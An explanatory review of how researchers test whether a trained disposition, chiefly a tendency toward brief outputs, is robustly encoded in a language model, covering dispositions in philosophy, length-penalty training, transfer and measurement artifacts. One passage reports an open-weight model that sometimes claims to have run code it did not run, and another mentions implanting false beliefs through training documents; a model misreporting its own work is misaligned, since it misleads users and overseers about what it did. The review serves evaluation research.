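# Testing whether a trained behavioural disposition in a language model is robustly encoded

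## What does it mean for a disposition to be robustly encoded?

A disposition is a language model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many tasks and situations, even if it doesn't show in every output. Developers train models to have dispositions such as answering briefly, admitting uncertainty and avoiding harm. A disposition is robustly encoded when the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store it so that the behaviour appears in new situations and persists despite contrary prompts and further training. This matters because developers can't test a model in every situation it will encounter. If a model behaves well on a few thousand test prompts, they want to know whether it will also behave well on different ones.

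A tendency toward short, efficient outputs is a convenient example because length is easy to measure, and tests for this tendency can go wrong in most of the ways that tests for honesty or caution can. "Efficient" means that the output still does what the user asked, so a proof that stops halfway is not efficient.

### Models and how training changes them

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. A tendency toward short answers is therefore a shift in these probabilities, including a higher chance that the end marker comes early. Because the draw is usually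 random, the same prompt can produce forty words once and two hundred the next time, so researchers estimate a tendency from many samples.

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, but it computes new intermediate values, called activations, for each input. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the usual layout as a stack of layers, with a vector of activations at each token position. In each layer, an attention mechanism moves information between positions, a small network processes it within each position, and both add their results to the vector. Anything a researcher adds to that vector by hand passes through all the later layers.

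Developers train a model in two stages, which *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) calls pre-training and post-training. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts the result to particular aims, such as following instructions, and three methods of doing so recur in the research on dispositions:

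- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants, for instance concise ones.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model as it stood before this stage serves as the reference point.
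- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. To train brevity, a developer might deduct points for every extra token.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does such training with less memory and compute. It keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$ instead of $W$.

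In *Lecture 13* of his course on post-training, Lambert ranks three ways to change a model's behaviour by increasing effect and effort: prompting the model, steering its activations, and training the behaviour into the weights. He writes that prompting gets "shockingly far, but not stable". Only training leaves a change in place when the prompt is gone and nobody is intervening in the activations, so robust encoding is a question about weights.

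### A disposition as a set of conditional claims

A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest proposal for what such a property is: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. For a language model, whose outputs are randomly sampled, the equivalent claim is "in situation S, the model would tend to do B". A disposition toward brevity is a set of these claims: asked for a definition, the model would tend to give one sentence; asked to repair a program, it would tend to return the repair without a long explanation; and so on, including for situations no one has tried. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) uses a similar definition: a stable tendency that appears across diverse tasks and is independent of accuracy on any one of them.

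The simple proposal has well-known counterexamples that bear directly on testing. For a disposition to show itself, the properties of the object that ground it (its causal basis) must work together with suitable surrounding conditions. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, sorts the counterexamples by which of these two fails.

In C. B. Martin's example, a device removes the basis of a disposition by cutting a live electric wire off from its generator whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish. In Bird's own example, a poison is still poisonous when the person who swallows it has already taken an antidote, because the antidote interferes with the conditions for poisoning and leaves the basis intact. Antidotes are also called masks, and the stock illustration is a fragile glass that would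 survive a blow because it is wrapped in packing material. A mimicker makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a man who hates styrofoam stood within earshot and tore apart any dish he heard struck.

In a language model, the weights are the natural candidate for a disposition's causal basis, and the prompt is part of the surrounding conditions. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asks for thorious explanations can mask a trained tendency toward brevity. A system prompt that asks for one-line replies, or a cap on output length, can mimic that tendency in a model that lacks it. Bird admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a disposition's basis has been removed or its display has only been blocked. In his example, an irascible man keeps his temper. A fast-acting drug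 that made him placid would remove the basis, whereas biting his tongue only blocks the display. The distinction is clearer for an ordinary language model, because prompts don't alter its weights. A contrary prompt can hide a disposition but cannot erase it from the weights, while further training can do either. A model may therefore pass a test of robustness to contrary prompts and fail a test of robustness to further training, or the reverse.

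A model that does not show a behaviour in one test may therefore still be disposed to it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The paper's own test prompts did not elicit this behaviour, and only another group's large automated search had found prompts that did. Strictly, this is not a mask, because nothing blocks the behaviour and the situations that trigger it are just rare. But a tester who sees no sign of the behaviour still cannot conclude that the disposition is absent.

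Passing one test does not prove that a disposition is present. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so either test alone would have been misleading.

Some philosophers think the counterexamples fail once the condition is fully specified. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with the majority reaction, hold that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. This view has some merit for language models, because a developer may want exactly the disposition "brief unless the user asks for detail", and then a long answer on request is not a failure. But Bird objects that no one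 can list every possible antidote, and likewise no tester can list every prompt that might lengthen an answer. A tester can, however, name the conditions in advance and claim only that the disposition holds under them.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose a different repair, which gives up the single conditional. On their account, an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases of C. A glass can then be fragile even if it would not break when packed, and one glass can be more fragile than another. The account suits language models because researchers already report rates over many prompts. Its main weakness also applies to them, since there is no neutral way to weight the cases. A test set made up mostly of coding questions can give a very different rate of brevity from one made up mostly of requests for letters.

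Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the same complaint about evaluations that collapse a tendency into one score. They also separate a tendency, which they call a propensity, from a capability. More capability is never a handicap in their model, whereas too much of a tendency can spoil a task as surely as too little. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the probability of success on a task is

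$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ mark the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task. Let $\theta$ be terseness. A question about a capital city has a high upper edge, and a request for a full proof a low one. A falling success rate by itself does not reveal whether a model has become too terse or too wordy.

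### Strength, breadth and resistance

"How much of the disposition does the model have?" is really three questions. How strong is the behaviour where it appears? How widely does it appear? How hard is it to remove? For brevity, strength in a situation S can be the proportion by which training shortens answers there,

$$E(S) = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{trained}}(S)}{L_{\text{start}}(S)},$$

where $L$ is average length and the starting model is the model before the training under study. Breadth is the range of situations in which $E(S)$ stays clearly above zero. Persistence, the measure of resistance, is the $E$ that remains under pressure divided by the $E$ without it. The starting model has to face the same pressure, since an instruction to explain in detail lengthens any model's answers.

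Two hypothetical models, both trained from the same starting model, show how far these can diverge. The figures are average answer lengths in tokens.

| Situation | Starting model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions like those in training | 400 | 120 | 300 |
| Letters and summaries, absent from training | 400 | 390 | 300 |
| Coding questions, with an instruction to explain in detail | 600 | 590 | 450 |
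| Coding questions, after further training on long answers | 700 | 690 | 525 |

Model A's answers to the coding questions are 70% shorter, compared with 25% for Model B. But almost none of Model A's shortening carries over to letters and summaries, and one instruction removes nearly all of it, for a persistence of about 2%. Model B's effect is modest but the same everywhere. Model B therefore has a weak but robustly encoded disposition, while Model A has something closer to a habit tied to one type of prompt. An evaluation that reported only the first row would wrongly rank Model A above Model B.

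Breadth and resistance go together in that example, but they need not. Slocum and colleagues include both among their three criteria for the depth of a belief. They also tried to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B with a system prompt alone, using the most convincing of twenty prompts. The model applied the false facts widely, including when it wrote code and made rough estimates several steps removed from the facts. But it often dropped them when it was told to reason from first principles or when a second model argued the other side. Wide use of a fact or habit is therefore poor evidence that it will survive a challenge.

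### Rival explanations of an observed behaviour

Suppose a trained model gives shorter answers than another model on a test. A robustly encoded disposition would explain this, but so would several less interesting causes, alone or together.

A result may reflect a flaw in the measurement. A length cap can cut off long answers and make two models look alike, and a grader can reward the appearance of a trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found across 56 models that 81–90% of the variation between models on a standard personality inventory came from a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale, whatever the item asked, compared with 9–16% in people. This is strong evidence against inferring character from such scores, but weaker evidence against the existence of dispositions. *Beliefs and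 Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives contrary evidence from behaviour, since highly capable models, unlike early ones, acted coherently enough for an underlying state of belief to predict their actions well. To test for measurement error, researchers can measure again with a different instrument and fresh prompts, including items on which the trait and the suspected bias would lead to opposite answers.

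Training may also have instilled only a surface style. A model can drop its greetings and write in clipped fragments but still reach the answer in just as roundabout a way. Sadasivan observed this with self-correction in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After training, the model produced phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that its first answer was wrong, it corrected the answer in 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% before training. A test can distinguish a surface style from the intended behaviour by scoring what the behaviour is meant to achieve, which for concision is a correct and complete answer in fewer tokens.

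A disposition's dependence on the prompt is easy to overlook because every test has some prompt. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the values that models display, used prompts to give each of five models the same five personas. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the model for 21%. The paper interprets the 21% as a sign of dispositions that persist across prompts, which seems fair, though more similar personas would presumably have left the models a larger share. Researchers test for this dependence by removing the prompt, rewording it, or replacing it with one that asks for the opposite.

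Then there is the possibility that any further training would have had the same effect, whatever it was meant to teach. A comparison with the starting model cannot rule this out. The remedy is a matched control, a model given the same amount and kind of training except for the ingredient under test. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, built such a pair at OpenAI: both models received the same training data for 95% of the computation, and only the last 5% differed. (Their "persistence" means the robustness of aligned behaviour, in particular, to adversarial pressure.)

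When the models being compared differ in size, the effect of size can be mistaken for a disposition, since a larger model may need fewer words for reasons unrelated to the training. Researchers test for this by comparing models of the same size and by repeating the same training at several sizes. Kane and colleagues, for instance, choose control models with a similar number of parameters. Size can also explain why training fails. Sadasivan found no method that changed a disposition without damaging content or producing only an imitation of style, but the largest of the five models had about 2.3 billion effective parameters, so we don't know what the same training would do in a model thirty times as large.

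## Does a trained tendency toward efficient outputs carry over to new tasks?

A trained tendency toward efficient outputs carries over to new tasks to a fair extent. In the best test so far, a model trained to reason briefly about mathematics also gave answers to science and law questions that were about a quarter as long as before, with little change in accuracy. There is much less evidence beyond this test. The evidence comes from small models, and nearly all of it concerns questions with one checkable answer. In a controlled experiment on wording, a preference for shorter forms spread to closely related phrases but hardly any further.

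### Efficient models and short models

Efficiency means output length at a given quality. Comparing the lengths of two models' answers therefore only makes sense where the answers are about equally good. An efficient model also spends its tokens where they help, so it writes more on hard problems than on easy ones. A model that gives forty tokens to every problem is short, but it will fail the problems that need four thousand. Three measurements tell these cases apart:

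- the token ratio, which is the average length of the trained model's answers divided by that of the starting model's answers to the same problems (in the notation of the previous section, $1 - E$)
- the change in accuracy on those problems
- the growth of length with difficulty, for instance the average length on a hard test set divided by the average length on an easy one

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) give figures for all three in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out its working before its final answer) with a length penalty on 3,200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder MATH500 set, and the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024. They also tested the starting model with an added instruction, "Please output as little as possible."

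| Test set | Starting model | Starting model with the instruction | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,629 tokens, 92.6% correct | 619 tokens, 87.7% | 218 tokens, 90.1% |
| MATH500 | 4,141 tokens, 92.4% | 3,614 tokens, 91.4% | 1,906 tokens, 91.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,816 tokens, 54.7% | 13,783 tokens, 49.7% | 9,056 tokens, 55.7% |

The trained model used 13% as many tokens as the starting model on GSM8K, the easiest set, 46% as many on MATH500 and 71% as many on AIME, the hardest. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH500. It gained one point on AIME, but that is only a third of a problem on a 30-problem set. The starting model used about 8 times as many tokens on AIME as on GSM8K, and the trained model about 42 times as many. Training therefore made the model's output length much more sensitive to difficulty, rather than making it always short. The starting model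 also wrote a reasoning section for every problem, while the trained model wrote one for only 26 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, 162 of 500 MATH500 problems and all 30 AIME problems.

This did not hold under a stronger penalty. With the penalty weight raised from 4 to 10, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on MATH500 and 42.3% on AIME, but still scored 87.6% on GSM8K. Anyone who tested that model on GSM8K alone would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

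In the paper's headline results, a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters appears to do even better, gaining accuracy on all three sets, but the MATH500 figure comes from a different penalty weight than the other two. At the weight used for the GSM8K and AIME figures, MATH500 accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 82.9% for the starting model. The 7-billion-parameter results are safer to rely on because they all come from one weight.

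### How a length penalty works

In its simplest form, a length penalty gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the reward

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the weight on length. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer, counts its tokens and computes its reward.
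3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the group has two correct answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 50 and 400. The rewards are 0.9, 0.7, −0.05 and −0.4, and their average is about 0.29. Subtracting it gives advantages of about +0.61 and +0.41 for the correct answers and −0.34 and −0.69 for the wrong ones. Both correct answers become more probable, and the shorter one gains more.

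The length penalty can cause problems when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because their rewards then differ only by length. On an easy problem this is harmless, and even intended. On a problem the model cannot solve, the update favours the shortest wrong answer, so the model learns to give up early. The penalty can also rank a long correct answer below a short wrong one. At the same $\lambda$, a correct answer of 1,200 tokens earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer of 100 tokens. If the training set includes proofs, a weight that suits word problems can therefore produce an always-short model.

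Researchers have changed the formula to avoid this. Ling and colleagues give wrong answers zero and correct answers

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{|y|}},$$

so that a correct answer always beats a wrong one. With $\alpha = 4$, cutting a correct answer from 400 tokens to 200 adds 0.083 to its reward, while cutting one from 10,000 to 5,000 adds only 0.017. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also applies its penalty to correct answers only and scales it by the difficulty of the question. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), on training a model to judge code, adds stricter conditions. Its penalty applies only to an answer that earns at least 0.9 of raw reward and is long for its group, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward. A rare success on a hard problem therefore costs nothing, however long it is. When the penalty applied continuously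 in a comparison run, median length fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but the model also took fewer steps (a median of 7 instead of 10) and its rate of what the paper calls "hack success" fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

How the advantage is calculated also matters. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of this kind, usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in the group is correct, the rewards differ only slightly, because of length, and the division makes those small differences count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Ling and colleagues tried GRPO and abandoned it because answers shrank very fast and training came to favour short answers over accurate ones.

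A second term usually limits how far the model drifts. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the first model's probabilities over answers have moved from the second's. The best possible $\pi_\theta$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Take two wordings that are equally correct, a short one $s$ and a long one $l$ with $\Delta$ more tokens. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything they share and leaves

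$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(l)} = e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is that best possible model.

The size of the shift therefore depends on the ratio of the two weights. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a saving of one token, a model that starts out using each wording half the time would end up using the short one 68% of the time at $\lambda = 0.03$ and 92% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0$ the shift has no such equilibrium, and only the length of training limits it.

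The same penalty can succeed or fail depending on the starting model, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes writes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied one penalty to two pretraining checkpoints of a model. Training from the later checkpoint, taken after 50,000 iterations, produced an accurate and fast model. Training from the earlier checkpoint failed because the model had not yet learned to solve the task in answers of medium length.

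The weight of the length penalty also matters. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a weight of 1.0 gave much shorter answers but little improvement over the base model, while 0.33 still cut length substantially and kept most of the gains. *DLER* (2025) describes how a penalty can narrow the range of problems a model learns from. It used the simplest kind of penalty, which gives no reward to an answer that exceeds a length limit. All 16 answers to a hard prompt then often received zero reward, so the model learned nothing from that prompt and learned mostly from easy ones. In one run, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. A model trained this way may look concise because it has learned mostly from problems it could already solve briefly.

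### Transfer beyond mathematics

In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested one of them, Qwen-4B, on four benchmarks from other fields. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and the fourth benchmark uses questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

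Their penalty is more selective than a flat penalty per token. They compare the probability the model gave each token with the average for that answer. Stretches where the model was relatively confident count as core reasoning, and the rest as redundant. In one answer, an early "Wait" had an above-average score and led the model to identify its misreading of the question. A later "Wait" had a very low score, reopened a step the model had already confirmed and wasted about 700 tokens. Two versions of the method act on redundant tokens once an answer exceeds its budget. Reward shaping reduces the credit these tokens receive in correct answers. Selective anchoring removes the KL constraint on them and directly lowers their probability.

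| Qwen-4B | Mathematics (average of four benchmarks) | Other fields (average of four benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6,132 tokens, 62.4% correct | 4,401 tokens, 59.62% |
| Reward shaping | 2,026 tokens, 62.3% | 1,179 tokens, 57.74% |
| Selective anchoring | 1,886 tokens, 61.0% | 935 tokens, 60.61% |

The shortening carried over in full to fields the models had not trained on, where they cut proportionally more than in mathematics. The token ratios are 0.33 and 0.31 in mathematics and 0.27 and 0.21 elsewhere. The accuracy changes are small and go in both directions. These results are good evidence that the tendency is broad, and they would be hard to explain as a habit tied to mathematical prompts.

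The four benchmarks still cover a limited range of tasks. All of them ask questions with a fixed correct answer, as the training problems did, and an average over the four can hide a loss on one. Zeng and colleagues list code generation and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes many steps and reacts to the results) as future work. Letters, summaries and open-ended advice differ even more from the training problems. The mathematics column also calls for caution, because a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer probably lowered the starting model's score.

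Results from Zeng and colleagues for a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, suggest that the penalty caused only part of the shortening. Ordinary GRPO, without their additions, cut average length on the mathematics benchmarks from 5,890 tokens to 4,461. Selective anchoring cut it to 2,023, at the same accuracy of 42.3%. More than a third of the shortening therefore came with ordinary reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that training capped answers at 4,096 tokens. An answer that ran over could not earn its reward, so the cap was effectively a length penalty.

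In other work, reinforcement learning has both shortened and lengthened outputs without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers shrank almost to nothing under ordinary GRPO but grew without limit under the paper's method when its length penalty was removed. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that, without a penalty, final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. Shorter outputs after training are therefore weak evidence that a length penalty worked, unless the outputs of a matched control trained without the penalty stayed long.

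The form of training also matters, since copying concise text evidently does not teach a model to reason concisely. Zeng and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning with the redundant parts cut, and it failed. They think the cuts removed self-corrections that later steps depended on, so the student model imitated jumps it had no basis for.

### Does the model come to prefer the shorter wording everywhere?

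Clark and colleagues studied a much smaller choice, with much better controls. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Many events allowed two correct wordings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. They tested whether a length penalty would replace this sensitivity to context with a fixed preference for the shorter form.

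The experiment had 24 runs, which covered four penalty weights (including zero), with and without the KL term, using three random seeds for each combination. Without the KL term, every positive penalty led the model to leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time on new sentences of the types used in training, so context could make almost no difference. With the KL term, the preference grew more gradually.

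In runs with neither the penalty nor the KL term, the preference for the short form ended anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the seed. A researcher who compared one penalised model with the starting model might therefore see a complete switch to the shorter wording and credit the penalty, even though chance alone can produce the same switch.

Clark and colleagues then tested constructions that the training had left out. The preference for dropping "that" spread reliably to other uses of the word, as in "sure (that) the door was locked", but much less to unrelated constructions. Of the four tested, only the genitive shifted ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL term. The choice between "all the cookies" and "all of the cookies" could hardly shift, because the starting model already used the short form nearly always. The choices between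 active and passive sentences and between "to" and "in order to" did not shift. The shorter forms in these last two pairs usually save two tokens, whereas dropping "that" saves one, so a general tendency to save tokens should have affected them most. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to drop "that", along with some looser habit that affected the genitive.

Brevity spread across whole subjects in one study but barely across grammar in the other, plausibly because Zeng and colleagues' model could use the same shortcut everywhere. Not rechecking a settled step saves tokens in law as it does in algebra, whereas each saving in the grammar experiment requires its own choice of words. If this explanation is right, trained brevity should carry over to tasks where the starting model wastes tokens in the same way as on the training tasks. A test of breadth should therefore include tasks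 where the waste takes another form, such as repeated caveats in advice. The comparison can only suggest this explanation, because the two models also differ in size and training.

The grammar experiment also exposes a weakness in the phrase "at a given quality". The checking program accepted either wording, so sentences that had become harder to read scored no lower. Shorter reasoning can also have drawbacks that an accuracy score misses. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question in settings that differed in ways that should not matter, such as whether the prompt described the user as paying. They measured how often the answer changed, beyond the changes that random sampling produces. In a separate test, they added misleading hints, such as a user's wrong guess.

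They shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by either inserting a sentence that declares the thinking finished or stating a token budget in the prompt. Both methods increased inconsistency, and when the prompt contained hints, skipping the reasoning nearly doubled it. Under the token budget, reasoning fell from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's response, and the models became less likely to mention the hint that had changed their answer. This may be partly because a shorter text has less room to mention anything.

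Neither method involves training, so these results don't contradict Zeng and colleagues. A model trained with a length penalty might keep the reasoning that makes its answers consistent, but stable benchmark accuracy does not establish that it does. Running the same tests on a trained model would measure quality better than accuracy alone.

### What an instruction achieves without training

A developer who wants short answers can ask for them. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works with three models and 330 general questions. Their system prompt asked for a complete answer within about 200 words, with the most important information first and no repetition. It cut total tokens by 45.3%, ranging from 17.5% for Mistral-7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. Quality fell slightly, from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10, according to an LLM judge (a language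 model that scores another model's outputs). The judge also rated 22.0% of the answers incomplete, up from 14.7%, though it agreed poorly with a human reader about missing content and tended to overreport it.

A trained model needs to be compared with this baseline for two reasons. The first is to find out what the training added. If a trained model's answers are 45% shorter, but the starting model could have shortened its answers as much on request, then training has changed the model's default rather than given it a new ability to be concise. That is still a real change in the weights, and it may be all the developer wanted.

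The other reason concerns transfer. A model that follows instructions can already be brief about almost anything when asked. Training that makes this existing behaviour the default could carry over to new tasks without the model having to learn brevity again in each one. Such transfer would show breadth but provide little evidence of resistance, because a default that was easy to train may also be easy to undo.

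Because models vary so widely, researchers cannot borrow the baseline from another study. Halving answer length would be a striking result for Mistral-7B but a poor one for Qwen2.5-3B, which shortens its answers by more than half when given one paragraph of instructions. The comparison has to use the same starting model on the same questions and report accuracy as well as length.

Ling and colleagues compared training with prompting and found that training shortened answers more. The instruction "Please output as little as possible" made the 7-billion-parameter model's answers 62% shorter on GSM8K and 13% shorter on MATH500, but 8% longer on AIME. The trained model's answers were 87%, 54% and 29% shorter on the same sets, and more accurate than the instructed model's on GSM8K and AIME. The instruction did not shorten the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K (738 tokens with it,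 720 without). However, they tested only one crude prompt, and a better one might close part of the gap. Using the most convincing of twenty prompts, as Slocum and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

Zeng and colleagues compare their 0.6-billion-parameter model with two methods that need no training, one that skips the reasoning and one that stops it early. These scored 10.3% and 16.0% on the mathematics benchmarks, against 42.3% for selective anchoring. The gap is probably inflated. Both methods scored exactly 0% on two of the four benchmarks, and the early-stopping method scored 0% on AMC but 13.3% on AIME, which is generally harder. The zeros look more like a failure to extract the answers than a failure to solve the problems. The test on other fields compares the trained models with the starting model under its normal prompt. Also testing the starting model with an instruction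 to be brief would show how much of the fall from 4,401 tokens to 935 required training.

One weakness of instructions is that a fixed word limit does not adjust to the difficulty of the question. When Alyosify and colleagues combined their 200-word instruction with a method that encourages the model to stop, Mistral-7B's answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260. This is only one question, but it illustrates why length has to be measured against difficulty for instructed models as well as trained ones.

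### After the penalty ends

A limited search found no study that trains a model with a length penalty, trains it further for another purpose, and then measures how much of the brevity remains. *Beyond the Verdict* comes closest. It switches its penalty on and off in phases during a single run, and compares this run with another that continues from the same checkpoint without the penalty. The run with the penalty gave shorter answers and avoided a late decline in reward. This is evidence that the schedule works as a whole, but testing whether the brevity persists would require giving both models the same later training without a penalty. Since reinforcement learning can lengthen answers on its own, later training might unintentionally remove a trained tendency toward brevity.

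## Could the apparent disposition come from the measurement?

An apparent disposition can come from the measurement. In one well-documented case, raising the maximum answer length changed the measured effect of training from a 15-point gain to an 8-point loss. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a flawed test gives the same wrong result each time. Researchers guard against them by counting the answers that the length limit cuts off, checking the scoring method, and testing on prompts written independently of the data used to train the model or fit the measuring instrument.

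### A gain that became a loss

Sadasivan tried to train small models to check their own work, admit uncertainty and act on feedback. Larger models produced 1,085 training examples in four stages, adding an eager tone, then rigour, then criticism, and finally a consistent format. Sadasivan used these examples to train Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, with LoRA. The trained model then appeared to do far better on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and its judged score for self-awareness rose by 33.9 points. A second check overturned both gains after Sadasivan had drafted a paper about them.

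The coding result depended on the output limit:

| Output limit | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% (24 problems) | 29.9% (49 problems) | +15.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% (59 problems) | 28.0% (46 problems) | −8.0 points |

An answer fails if the token limit cuts it off before the code is complete. When the limit was doubled from 512 tokens, the starting model solved 35 more problems and the trained model solved three fewer, which suggests that the lower limit had mainly been cutting off the starting model. Sadasivan's explanation is that the trained model began with long reasoning and reached the 512-token limit before completing its code. But in that case, the trained model's score should have risen when the limit was doubled. The reversal doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

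An LLM judge scored self-awareness by rating answers to 500 test cases. In the first round, the judge's prompts differed between the trained model and the starting model, and the judge rewarded hedging phrases typical of the training data whether or not a hedge was warranted. When Sadasivan scored both models with identical prompts and settings, the trained model got 12.07 out of 25 and the starting model got 12.39.

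Wording could also be mistaken for ability in the self-correction test from the first section. A judge that looked for phrases such as "let me reconsider" would have counted the training as a success, but the recovery rate fell from 10.5% to 7.5%. That drop is small, so the safest conclusion is that recovery did not improve. In a test of 200 conversations, for example, the drop would be from 21 recoveries to 15, which chance could easily produce.

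Larger models did no better. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding evaluation. Sadasivan found that 89% of the teachers' responses in its training data were essays rather than code, and the model had learned to write essays about code. After Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, was trained on questions about French cooking, the share of required facts in its answers fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although the training answers contained the correct facts. Sadasivan argues that training mostly reinforced the style because every example had the same tone and layout but different facts. This is plausible but untested. Training another model on the same facts in varied styles would test it.

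### How much room an answer needs

Output limits are a particular problem in research on brevity because they hurt the wordier model most. Zeng and colleagues, whose length-penalty experiments appear in the previous section, also ran their starting model with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Its score on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the limit. Under a more generous limit, their trained models wrote answers of about the same average length as these truncated ones and kept nearly all of the original accuracy, so training had done more than cut answers short. But a researcher who compared the models only under a tight limit could mistake shorter answers for much better mathematics.

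The token limit a model needs depends on the model and the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, while on another test, raising it further to 4,096 changed almost nothing. Yet *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning from 72.2% to 53.5%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that even a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off up to 11.4% of responses on AIME, compared with less than 1% on MATH-500. On AIME, the models that write longer reasoning hit the limit more often.

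*DiffAdapt* (2025) describes a practical way to choose a token limit, which is to run each model with a generous limit first, such as 32,000 tokens, and then set the limit near its longest answer. For Qwen3-4B, this gave about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. When comparing a starting model with a trained one, both should get the limit that suits the model with the longer answers.

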